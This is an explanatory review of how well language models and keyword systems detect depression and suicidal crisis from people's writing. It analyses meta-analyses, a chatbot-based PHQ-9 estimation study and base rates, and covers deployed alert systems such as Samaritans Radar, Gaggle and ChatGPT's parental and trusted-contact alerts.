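Results varied widely around both averages. In Fisher and colleagues' analysis, real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy. The variance they report implies that the true accuracy in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 94%. Zhang and colleagues report the equivalent range for correlations, 0.14 to 0.85. A clinic can't infer from either average how well a model would work on its own patients.

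Fisher and colleagues' balanced accuracy was lower, at 0.71, but only 16 studies reported enough data to calculate it. Part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.71 may therefore come from comparing different sets of studies.

In social media studies, the results depend heavily on how depression was labelled. Phiri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 in the 16 studies that used a questionnaire or diagnostic criteria, and 0.72 in the 20 that used neither. The 0.47 is more relevant to detecting depression, though it is still well above the 0.16 that Kelley and colleagues found in tweets.

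When a study had tried several models on the same data, all three reviews used the best result. The best result is partly luck, as with the choice of inputs for DASentimental, so using it raises the pooled figures.

Reusing one dataset has a similar effect across a field. If 73 teams each tested a model with a true accuracy of 75% on the same 47 people, the luckiest team could expect to report about 90%, assuming independent errors. Later teams copy the methods that scored best on those 47 people. Fisher and colleagues pooled only one result per dataset, which keeps DAIC-WOZ from dominating the average but doesn't correct for years of tuning on the same interviews. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out models built only on public datasets.

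Zhang and colleagues may have counted some people more than once. Three of the 15 models they analyzed come from one Thai study, with 80 participants each. They treat these as three separate groups, but Fisher and colleagues list the study as having 80 people in total. All three models did well, and they are three of the five behind the finding that embeddings beat traditional features.

Zhang and colleagues also dropped papers from before 2024 that had fewer citations than years since publication. If impressive results attract more citations, this rule raises the average. The effect was probably small, because the rule removed only 68 papers, and fewer than 1% of the papers that passed it ended up in the analysis.

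Each review tested for publication bias and reported finding none. The tests check for the lopsided pattern that appears when small studies with poor results stay unpublished. The Egger test gave p = 0.25 for Fisher and colleagues' accuracy figures, 0.28 for Zhang and colleagues and 0.21 for Phiri and colleagues. Trim-and-fill, a related method that estimates how many studies are missing, added none to the main results and one to Fisher and colleagues' balanced accuracy, which fell from 0.71 to 0.70.

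These results don't rule out bias. Zhang and colleagues had only 15 models, which differed so much that the tests could easily miss a real bias. Phiri and colleagues write that their test "confirmed the absence of publication bias", but a second one, Begg and Mazumdar's, gave p = 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests also detect only differences between small and large studies. If studies of every size report their best model, or use labels that are too easy to predict, all the results are inflated together and the tests don't detect it.

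## Estimating depression from conversations with a chatbot

DAIC-WOZ is small, and its interviewer sets the topics. Mental health chatbots collect far more text, their users talk about whatever they like, and some of those users also fill in a questionnaire. Seven employees of Slingshot AI, the American company that makes the chatbot Ash, used such data in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*. Ash draws on methods such as cognitive behavioral therapy. Investors had put $93 million into Slingshot by the time it released Ash in July 2025, according to Tech Brew (2025).

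The team studied 3,953 people who had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash and then exchanged at least 10 messages with it within a week. They trained a model to estimate the PHQ-9 score from that week's conversation alone. Most people had high scores, as one would expect of people looking for help. The average was 16 out of 27, and 82% scored 10 or more.

### Turning a language model into a scoring model

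A language model normally produces text one word at a time. It converts everything so far into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer turns these into a probability for each possible next word. The team took Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, and replaced the last layer with a regression head. This multiplies each internal number h by a weight w and adds up the results, plus a constant b:

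score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Suppose there were only three internal numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 3, −2 and 4 and a constant of 5. The estimate would be (2 × 3) + (−1 × −2) + (0.5 × 4) + 5 = 15. Training adjusts the weights of the regression head to make the estimates match the questionnaire scores. It also adjusts a small set of extra weights inside the language model but leaves the original 27 billion unchanged.

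A regression head avoids some of the problems that Lin found with prompted ratings, because nobody has to word a request or choose an answer format. However, it returns only a total, so an estimate of 15 doesn't show which symptoms a person has, or whether they include suicidal thoughts, which 61% of these Ash users reported on the questionnaire.

The model's input was up to 300 messages per person, with a median of 80, and it included Ash's replies. Those replies could allow the same shortcut as in DAIC-WOZ, since a chatbot's follow-up questions also depend on what the person has told it. The team cites Burdisso and colleagues' work on that shortcut but reports no test with only the users' messages or only Ash's. The team also doesn't say whether Ash had access to the questionnaire answers. If it did, its replies might partly reveal the score. If it didn't, relying on the replies would be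 less of a problem than in DAIC-WOZ, because the model would also receive them when Slingshot used it. But the estimates might then change whenever Slingshot updated Ash, and the model might not work with another chatbot.

### Scores for people without a questionnaire

The team had 3,111 people with real scores to train on, after setting aside 420 for deciding when to stop training and 422 for the final test. Only 125 of all 3,953 users scored between 0 and 4, the range for minimal symptoms, so the model had little chance to learn how people with few symptoms talk to Ash.

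Most Ash users had never completed the PHQ-9, and the team used some of their conversations to fill this gap. They gave these people pseudo-labels, which are scores that a model estimates and that researchers then treat as real scores during training. They did this in two stages:

1. They showed Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, some conversations with known scores and asked it to estimate scores for other users. They kept only the 521 people whom it placed below 10, because low scores were scarce.
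2. They trained their own model on the real scores and these 521 estimates, then used it to score another 1,892 people across the whole range. They trained a new model on everything, had it score the same people again, and repeated the training.

This brought the training set to 5,524 people.

Pseudo-labels don't show how these people would really have answered. If Opus tends to score people who joke about their misery too low, the new model can learn the same mistake. But pseudo-labels let the model train on a wider variety of conversations and a better balance of high and low scores. Everyone in the test group had a real questionnaire score, so mistakes copied from Opus would count as errors in the test. Kelley and colleagues, by contrast, used the same doubtful labels for both training and testing in their keyword experiment.

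The table shows how much the pseudo-labels helped. The third column weights the five PHQ-9 severity bands equally, so errors on low scores, which are rare, count for more.

| Training | Mean error | Mean error, bands weighted equally | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scores only | 4.07 | 4.67 | 0.64 |
| + estimates by Opus | 4.26 | 4.49 | 0.63 |
| + estimates by the team's own model | 3.96 | 4.26 | 0.66 |
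| Real scores only, with errors in rare bands penalized more | 4.26 | 4.31 | 0.65 |
| Final model (average of two models trained with pseudo-labels) | 3.98 | 4.22 | 0.67 |

The improvement was small. Penalizing errors in the rare bands more heavily lowered the figures in the third column almost as much as the pseudo-labels did, and it needed no extra data. However, it slightly increased the ordinary mean error. The model trained on real scores alone already had a correlation of 0.64, so nearly all of the final accuracy came from the 3,111 questionnaires.

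### Accuracy on 422 users

The final correlation was 0.67 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.72) in 422 people. The AUC was 0.88 at the usual cut-off of 10 and at least 0.80 at every cut-off from 3 to 24. The paper cites correlations of 0.45 or lower from earlier studies of therapy transcripts, and of 0.29 to 0.39 for Facebook posts and text messages. The larger training set, the stronger language model and people's willingness to tell a mental health chatbot about their symptoms probably all helped, but the study can't separate their effects. It also reports no measure of anxiety or stress, so the model may be detecting general distress, as the model trained on tweets seemed to.

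If scores were normally distributed, predicting the average score for everyone would give a mean error of about 5.1 points. The model's mean error of 3.98 points is a little over a fifth lower.

At a cut-off of 10, the sensitivity was 0.92 and the specificity 0.64. About 80% of the test group scored 10 or more, so, as the team reports, a program that flagged everyone would have been right 80% of the time. Based on its sensitivity and specificity, the model was right about 86% of the time, only slightly more often. The gain is larger at a cut-off of 15, where flagging everyone would be right 59% of the time and the model was right about 76% of the time. Among people who have come for help, the model is therefore more useful for judging how severe their symptoms are than for identifying who would screen positive.

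The team also sorted the estimates into severity bands. Each row of the table shows where the model placed the people whose questionnaires put them in that band:

| Questionnaire | Minimal | Mild | Moderate | Moderately severe | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (0–4) | 1 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 29 |
| Mild (5–9) | 0 | 31 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 54 |
| Moderate (10–14) | 1 | 13 | 46 | 23 | 9 | 92 |
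| Moderately severe (15–19) | 0 | 7 | 35 | 54 | 24 | 120 |
| Severe (20–27) | 0 | 2 | 18 | 56 | 51 | 127 |

The model put 43% of people in the right severity band and 88% within one band of it. Rating everyone "moderately severe" would have put 80% within one band, but the team takes the 88% as support for using the estimates to monitor people by severity band.

The model put only 1 of the 29 people with minimal symptoms in the right band, and gave 10 of the 29 a score of 10 or more. It classified 51 of the 127 people with severe symptoms as severe and put most of the rest one band too low. A cut-off of 10 would have missed only two of the 127.

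(Counting from this table gives a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.60, not 0.92 and 0.64. The likely reason is that the team rounded the estimates before sorting them into bands, so that 9.6 became 10.)

### Why the estimates are pulled towards the average

The model overestimates low scores and underestimates high ones because a conversation is usually compatible with many scores. If people who write a certain kind of message have scores anywhere from 8 to 22, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, perhaps 15. Someone in that group who scored 8 gets an estimate 7 points too high.

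For a well-fitted linear model, it is possible to calculate how strong the pull should be. The average estimate for people with a given true score is

average + r² × (true score − average).

Here r² is 0.67² = 0.45 and the average is 16. People with a true score of 2 would get an estimate of 16 − 0.45 × 14 = 9.7 on average, and people with a true score of 25 would get 20. This is close to what happened. The estimates for people with minimal symptoms were off by 6.4 points on average, and most of them fell in the mild band.

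Stretching the estimates away from the average would restore their spread, but it would also increase the errors for many people near the middle. Only better information about each person can improve both the spread and the errors. The team asked Opus to "avoid compressing scores toward the middle", but an instruction can't supply information that is missing from the conversation.

Estimates can also cluster too closely when the model hasn't been trained on questionnaire scores. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) had ten open language models estimate how 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behavior had answered eight questionnaires, using a month of their private Instagram messages. The questionnaires covered experiences such as hostility from peers, support and belonging, but not depression itself. The estimates for belonging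 were 74% to 76% accurate, on a scale where 100% means a perfect match. But for belonging and four of the other questionnaires, the correlations with the adolescents' own answers were between −0.23 and 0.06. The estimates for belonging were fairly close to most adolescents' scores but didn't distinguish those who felt that they belonged from those who didn't.

The models did best on experiences that were visible in the messages. The highest correlation, 0.38, was for how often the adolescents communicated online about mental health problems and self-harm. Perceived support was much harder to estimate, because the models took kind messages as evidence that the recipient felt supported. When Ding and colleagues improved the search for relevant messages, the estimates of support became less accurate. Finding more kind messages did not help the models estimate how the adolescents felt about them.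 Ash's users describe their feelings to the chatbot directly, which may be one reason the correlation in the Ash study was much higher.

### Questionnaire answers that contradict the conversation

Some of the model's errors could be errors in the questionnaire scores. A person might answer "not at all" to the question about sleep to get through the form quickly, then tell Ash about lying awake every night. To estimate how often this happens, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversations and PHQ-9 answers of 750 people from the training data, look for evidence for and against each score, and decide whether the conversation pointed to a clearly different severity.

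| Severity band | People | Contradicted by the conversation | Same answer to all nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51 | 33.3% | 25.5% |
| Mild | 180 | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| Moderate | 178 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Moderately severe | 167 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Severe | 174 | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| All | 750 | 10.1% | 7.1% |

The four higher bands are nearly equal in size, and people with low scores are much more common in the sample than among Ash users in general, although the paper calls the sample random. If each band were weighted by its real share of users, about 8% of scores would be contradicted.

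The team notes that identical answers are most common in the minimal and severe bands, where the model also makes its largest errors, and treats this as a sign of careless answering. Most of that pattern follows from how the answers add up. Nine identical answers can only total 0, 9, 18 or 27, so nobody in the moderate band, from 10 to 14, could have given them. Someone in the severe band can give them only by reporting every symptom nearly every day, which may well be true of a person who is very ill.

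The contradictions are better evidence, especially in the minimal band. It is odd for someone to seek out a mental health chatbot, report no symptoms and then describe several. But Opus's verdicts may make the problem look bigger than it is, because people talk to Ash about what is going wrong, so even someone with few symptoms will provide material that looks like evidence of depression. The team doesn't report having clinicians check any of the verdicts. Also, the PHQ-9 covers the two weeks before the first conversation, while the messages come from the week after it.

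Errors in the PHQ-9 scores can explain only part of the gap between 0.67 and a perfect correlation. If Ash users answer the PHQ-9 as consistently as Kroenke and colleagues' patients did (r = 0.84), a perfect measure of the underlying state could have a correlation of at most √0.84 ≈ 0.92 with their scores.

### The same model where fewer people are depressed

In the test group, 91% of the people whom the model flagged at a cut-off of 10 really had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. This positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. If p is the base rate,

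positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The table applies the model's sensitivity of 0.92 and specificity of 0.64 to groups of 1,000 people. A "case" means a questionnaire score of 10 or more, not a diagnosis.

| Base rate | Cases flagged | Cases missed | Non-cases flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 736 | 64 | 72 | 91% |
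| 50% | 460 | 40 | 180 | 72% |
| 25% | 230 | 20 | 270 | 46% |
| 10% | 92 | 8 | 324 | 22% |
| 5% | 46 | 4 | 342 | 12% |

At a base rate of 80%, false alarms are rare mainly because there are few non-cases to flag. At 10%, the model flags 416 people, and 324 of them are false alarms. Among the people it doesn't flag, a third are missed cases at a base rate of 80%, compared with just over 1% at 10%.

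The specificity of 0.64 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.74, because only 83 people in the test group scored below 10. At a base rate of 10%, the share of flags that are correct could therefore be from 18% to 28%.

All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new population, which they may not. The severity table suggests that they would change only modestly if only the mix of scores changed. The model flagged 98% of people with severe symptoms but 85% of those with moderate ones, so sensitivity would be lower in a population where most cases are moderate. It flagged 43% of people with mild symptoms and 34% of those with minimal ones, so specificity would be slightly higher where most non-cases have minimal symptoms.

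A change in what people write about could matter much more. Even the least depressed people in the study had chosen to talk to a mental health chatbot. The model was never trained on the kind of text people write when they ask a general chatbot for recipes or help with spreadsheets. If that text contains nothing the model can use, the estimate could end up near the average real score in the training data, which is well above 10. A company that applied the model to all users of a general chatbot might then flag most of them.

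For rarer problems, an even smaller share of flags would be right. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a base rate of 1%, it would be about 1 in 40. Sorting the true flags from the false ones can take a lot of work. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* describes a search of more than six million pieces of text from teenagers' phones for words related to suicide. In one group of 208 teenagers, the researchers read all 8,247 flagged entries to separate real suicidal thoughts from jokes and exaggeration.

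### When people stop answering questionnaires

An inaccurate estimate may still be better than none. Clinicians and app developers like to track symptoms by repeating the PHQ-9, but many people soon stop answering it. The Slingshot team cites an analysis of eight digital health studies with over 100,000 participants, in which half the participants had dropped out after 5.5 days. In another study it cites, people who were more depressed at the start tended to drop out earlier, and those who didn't improve stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who did. The remaining answers therefore make a treatment look better than it is.

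Suppose 100 people start with a score of 16. After two months, half have improved to 8 and half are still at 16, so the true average is 12. If 40 of the 50 who improved answer the questionnaire but only 20 of the other 50 do, the average score among those who answer is 10.7. The average improvement appears to be 5.3 points, but it is really 4.

Now suppose a model estimates the scores of the 40 people who didn't answer, and its estimates are pulled towards the average of 16 as before. The ten who improved get an average estimate of 12.4 instead of 8, and the other 30 get 16. Combining these estimates with the 60 real answers gives an overall average of 12.4, an apparent improvement of 3.6 points. That is much closer to the true improvement, even though the estimates for the people who improved are on average more than 4 points too high. Text-based estimates could therefore be useful for evaluating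 a treatment across many people before they are accurate enough to guide one person's care.

The example assumes that the model works equally well for people who don't answer questionnaires, and nobody has tested this. Everyone in Slingshot's test group had completed the PHQ-9. The people with pseudo-labels had not, but their scores came from models, so they can't be used to test the assumption. Slingshot could test it by persuading a random sample of non-responders to fill in the questionnaire, for example by paying them. Even if the model did well, it couldn't track depression in people who stop using Ash, because they stop producing text as well as answers.

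### Following one person over time

The study used one questionnaire and one week of conversation per person, so it did not measure how well the estimates track changes in a person's symptoms. People may also write differently in their first week, when they explain why they came, than in later weeks.

Clinicians generally regard a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful. If the pull towards the average affects changes in the same way as differences between people, the estimate for someone who improves from 16 to 8 would fall by only 3.6 points, and a real recovery would look too small to be meaningful. But some errors might cancel out. If someone always writes more gloomily than they feel, the model may overestimate their depression by the same amount every time and still get the change right. Only repeated questionnaires from the same people can show which effect is stronger. The team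 accepts that the model needs such a test before anyone uses it to send alerts.

A larger study, *Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (Brindle, Bonanno and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 12 weeks of written messages from 12,043 patients to their human therapists on Talkspace, an American online therapy service. The patients in this study filled in the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 repeatedly, about every three weeks. A small language model rated each message or run of messages for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral tone. A second program then divided the patients into two groups by how these emotions changed over time, without using their questionnaire scores.

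The smaller group, with 3,813 patients, typically expressed more anger and disgust and less joy. Its members were more likely to get worse and less likely to improve substantially. Across all patients, 33% improved substantially on depression and 38% on anxiety, while about a fifth got worse on each. The difference between the groups shows that the messages contain some information about how a treatment is going. But the program formed the groups from all 12 weeks of messages, the same period in which the patients improved or got worse, so the result doesn't establish that a therapist could have known at week 3 who would do badly by week 12.

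Brindle and colleagues also left out patients with more than four weeks between any two of their first five questionnaires. This makes the analysis cleaner but removes many of the people for whom passive monitoring would be most useful. Some of the remaining patients dropped out, so the fall in the average PHQ-9 score, from 13.6 at the start to 8.5 at week 12, may partly reflect which patients were still answering.

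### Acting on an estimate

The Slingshot team suggests that Ash could use the estimates to change its approach when someone isn't improving, recommend professional care or refer the conversation to a human reviewer. It cites evidence that patients in psychotherapy do better when a monitoring system alerts therapists that a patient isn't improving. Those systems rely on patients' own answers and on a therapist who already knows the patient. An alert based on a less accurate estimate, with only a chatbot to respond to it, might not have the same benefit.

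Researchers at Columbia University are developing something similar for teenagers, an app that would nudge those at risk towards more positive thoughts. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), they found that language models can predict depressed mood within days from text entered on a smartphone. A randomized trial could test whether the nudges help, which accurate predictions alone would not show. It would make predictions for everyone, send nudges to only half of those at risk and compare how the two halves feel some weeks later.

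People may also not know that they are being monitored in this way. An ethics board exempted the Ash study from full review under American research rules that don't require consent for secondary research on data that can't readily identify anyone. The paper describes no consent procedure. People who signed up for Ash in mid-2025 opted in to the use of their de-identified data, but it is unclear whether everyone in the study did. Agreeing to research is also different from agreeing to have a chatbot estimate one's depression every week.

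Participants in the other studies consented more explicitly. Talkspace's patients and therapists gave written consent to research before using the platform, and Ding and colleagues obtained consent from all participants and from the parents of those under 18. But about two thirds of the Instagram messages were written by other people in the conversations, who had not joined the study. Ding and colleagues removed names and other identifying details automatically, ran all the models on their own secure system and did not read the messages themselves.

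Slingshot withholds the conversations for privacy reasons and the code because it is proprietary. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to check the results or test the model on users of another chatbot. All seven authors own equity in Slingshot, which has a commercial interest in passive monitoring.

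## People flagged by mistake, and people missed

The Slingshot team wants further tests before anyone uses its model to send alerts. Other organizations already run, or used to run, systems that read people's writing and alert somebody. Three of the best documented are a charity's Twitter app, monitoring software in American schools, and crisis detection in ChatGPT. These systems look for signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, rather than estimating a PHQ-9 score, and the school software also looks for threats and nudity. But they can make the same two errors as the models in earlier sections, flagging people who are fine and missing people who are not.

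### Samaritans Radar

On October 29, 2014, the British emotional support charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free app that it described as an online safety net (Samaritans, 2014). After a Twitter user signed up on a website, Radar searched the tweets of people they followed for keywords and phrases that academic experts had helped choose. If a tweet matched, Radar emailed the user a link to it and advice on how to offer support, but sent nothing to the person who wrote it.

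The charity reasoned that some people post about their troubles hoping someone will respond, and that their friends may not see the post in time. It also cited a 2013 study that found an association between suicide rates and the rate of tweets from users judged to be at risk. But an association between rates is weak evidence that a particular person is in danger because their tweet contains a certain phrase.

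Like the emotion lexicons applied to suicide notes, keyword matching ignores context. The Psychologist gives the example of "I want to kill myself", which people often write as an exaggeration. Some Twitter users mocked the Radar app for its false alarms, according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*. These examples show the kind of mistake Radar made, but not how often it happened.

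Consent was a bigger problem than accuracy. Samaritans acknowledges that nobody notified the people being monitored or asked for their agreement. Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help* recounts that when people complained, the charity suggested they make their tweets private or join a list of excluded accounts. Both options required people to know that Radar existed. Making tweets private also cut them off from strangers who might have offered support.

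Critics also pointed out that subscribers didn't have to be friends. A bully could follow someone, sign up and receive an email whenever that person seemed to be at a low point. A more accurate app would have made this worse, because it would have given the bully more reliable information.

Samaritans suspended Radar on November 7, nine days after the launch, and apologized a week later. It closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted all the data, so it is probably too late to find out how accurate the alerts were.

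Twitter already had a less intrusive procedure. If a user reported that someone seemed suicidal, Twitter's staff checked the report and, if they agreed, sent both people the charity's contact details. This relied on a worried reader reporting the tweet, so it didn't help if nobody saw it, which was the problem Radar was meant to solve.

### Software that reads students' school accounts

Gaggle is one of several companies that sell monitoring software to American schools. Its software can scan a student's Google or Microsoft account, including emails, documents and calendar entries, according to the AI Incident Database. Gaggle says "trained safety professionals" check the flagged material for false positives before the company reports it to a school.

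The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using Gaggle in November 2023. Alerts overwhelmed its staff within weeks, and the superintendent blamed insufficient training, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district*.

The best available count of false alarms comes from the same district. The Associated Press obtained the district's records through a public records request, and Fortune (2025) published the analysis. In ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. In one case, Gaggle detected possible nudity in a photography class's work, and the school called the students to the principal's office.

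If Gaggle describes its process correctly, these false alarms remained after human review, and the software alone would have produced more.

The count is a limited measure of accuracy because it covers one district, mixes distress with other concerns, and depends on the judgment of officials who had to deal with the alerts. It also omits students in trouble whom Gaggle didn't flag, so nobody can calculate Gaggle's sensitivity from it. Companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, and most of what outsiders know comes from schools that kept their own records.

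*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, part of an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that the monitoring software Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in the Vancouver, Washington, school district between October 2023 and October 2024. That was about 10% of enrollment. At an arts school in the district, the share was about one in four. Students there may write more fiction and personal work, which the software could mistake for distress or threats, or more of them may really have been struggling. It isn't possible to tell which from the counts alone. One student at the school had to see the principal because of a short story with a mildly violent scene.

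School staff defend even the alerts that don't involve an emergency. Chele Pierce, a high school counselor, told the reporters that an alert gives her a chance to meet a student she may not know and build a relationship. That benefits some students, but the benefit is much smaller than preventing a suicide or an attack, the main reason schools buy the software. *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that no independent research shows such monitoring makes students safer. A fair test would introduce the software in randomly chosen schools first and compare self-harm, violence and use of counseling with schools still waiting for it.

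Current and former students in Lawrence, including high school journalists, have sued their school district in federal court. They allege "drag-net searches" of everyone's writing without any suspicion of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. The district later asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district did not tell the court it had switched to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring.

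### How ChatGPT detects a crisis

ChatGPT has many more users than any school system, and people use it for everything from recipes to confessions. OpenAI published estimates of how many show signs of a crisis in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Sign | Share of users in a given week |
|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
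| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

(The groups overlap. OpenAI gives no figures for depression, anxiety or stress.)

0.15% of 900 million weekly users is 1.35 million people. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates considerably. It also says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't say how many false positives there are.

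The estimate of 1.35 million is very uncertain because the error rates are unknown. If 0.15% is simply the share of users a detector flagged, then with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, only about 0.06% of users would really have shown these signs, and about two thirds of the flags would be wrong. With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99.99%, the true share would be about 0.28%. The real number of people could therefore be well below or well above the estimate, even if the detector classifies nearly everyone correctly.

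OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of distress and recommend a crisis line. Separate programs called classifiers check for content to block. In September 2025, OpenAI began passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which follow the company's safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

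OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes two weaknesses in the company's chatbot safeguards. Classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and in long conversations the chatbot might recommend a crisis line at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

OpenAI has since tried to make ChatGPT take more context into account. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model now writes short "safety summaries" of worrying parts of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In internal tests on difficult cases, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe responses remain. The summaries scored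 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some must contain errors, and an error about someone's risk could affect how ChatGPT treats that person in later conversations.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

For most adults, ChatGPT responds to a crisis only within the conversation. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might report threats against other people to the police but was not reporting self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

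In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. When the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation and contacts the parents if it sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* concedes that some alerts will be false alarms but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent.

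Adults got a similar option in May 2026, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to notify the contact. The message gives the general reason for concern but no details of the chat, and it includes a warning from OpenAI that its systems may have misinterpreted the conversation.

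Trusted Contact avoids several of Radar's faults. Users opt in, choose who receives the alert and can withdraw at any time. But they have to set it up themselves, and those who most need an alert may be the least likely to have done so. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setting it up may be difficult for someone in a crisis.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in 2026. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts on various subjects from teen test accounts, before and after a teen version of ChatGPT launched in August. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered any. The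 testers also found that, after the launch, ChatGPT failed to recommend crisis help in more than one in four of the cases that warranted it.

ChatGPT sent two parent alerts in response to 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. The alerts' sensitivity can't be calculated as 2 in 251 (0.8%), because a prompt can warrant a crisis resource without being serious enough to alert a parent, and one alert could cover several prompts.

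OpenAI disputes the results. It told Reuters that linking two accounts can take hours and that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, Reuters report in Geo News, 2026). Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, in some cases more than three hours, and still produced no timely alerts.

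If alerts had been active on 13 accounts and none arrived, the true chance of an alert on such an account would probably be below about 21% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). If alerts had been active on only five, the chance could be as high as 45%. OpenAI could settle the dispute by giving independent testers accounts on which it has confirmed that alerts are working.

Common Sense Media suspects that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of a single conversation. Waiting for a pattern would reduce false alarms from homework, song lyrics and jokes. It would also delay or prevent an alert about a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time.

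Some teenagers may not get the teen version. OpenAI says it automatically moves users to the teen version if they seem to be under 18. In Common Sense Media's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched, even after the testers wrote that they were 13.

### A woman who confided only in ChatGPT

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and in late 2024 she had used the word "depression". But they didn't know how bad it was, and neither did her best friend or her therapist. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop, in which it had been playing a therapist called Harry. Her mother, Laura Reiley, shared them with NPR, which reported the story in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

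ChatGPT responded to signs of danger by recommending the American crisis line, 988, so this was not simply a failure of detection. It is not known whether Rottenberg called, and nothing connected the conversation to a person who could help. OpenAI had no alerts to parents or trusted contacts at the time, and parental alerts would not have covered a 29-year-old. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs contact with a person trained to assess the risk.

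Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Rottenberg might also have told nobody anyway. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether an alert would have saved her. But this case shows that a text can contain information that the people closest to the writer don't have, which is the strongest argument for trying to detect distress in writing.

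It also shows why counting alerts is not enough to judge a system. False alarms leave a record because somebody has to deal with them, but a missed case is discovered only if something terrible happens and someone then reads the text. Many other missed cases must go unnoticed, including those of people who were badly depressed for months and eventually recovered without help.

### What a wrong flag can do

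**Contact with the police.** A 13-year-old girl was arrested after her school's monitoring software flagged an offensive joke she had made in an online chat with classmates, according to Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*. Futurism reports that such alerts have also led to involuntary detentions, and that schools in states such as Tennessee and Florida must tell the police when a student hints at violence. These case reports don't establish what share of alerts lead to arrest or detention. They concern apparent threats rather than depression, but the same software looks for both, and a student who writes about death in a dark mood could be mistaken for a threat.

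A mistaken alert to a parent may cause only an awkward conversation, but it could do more damage if the teenager fears the parent's reaction. OpenAI's preference for sending an alert when in doubt depends on most parents responding well. Most probably will, but this may be less likely when a teenager confides in a chatbot because they can't talk at home.

**Loss of privacy.** The evidence for this harm is firmer. While reporters were investigating Gaggle, school officials sent them links to screenshots of students' writing, some of it about suicide attempts. The officials hadn't realized that anyone with a link could open the files without a password. Gaggle now requires a login to open the files after 72 hours. It says they must stay open until then because school staff often receive alerts on their phones late at night. Correct alerts can cause this harm too, and the most sensitive records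 were those about students who really had attempted suicide.

**Stigma, work and insurance.** A record that someone was once flagged could outlast the crisis or mistake that caused it, and an employer or insurer who saw it might treat the person differently. This risk is plausible but undocumented for these three systems. It would be hard to document because people who are turned down for a job rarely learn the real reason. The risk depends mainly on who can see the flag and how long it is kept, so it is much lower for a notification to one trusted friend than for a file in a school's records.

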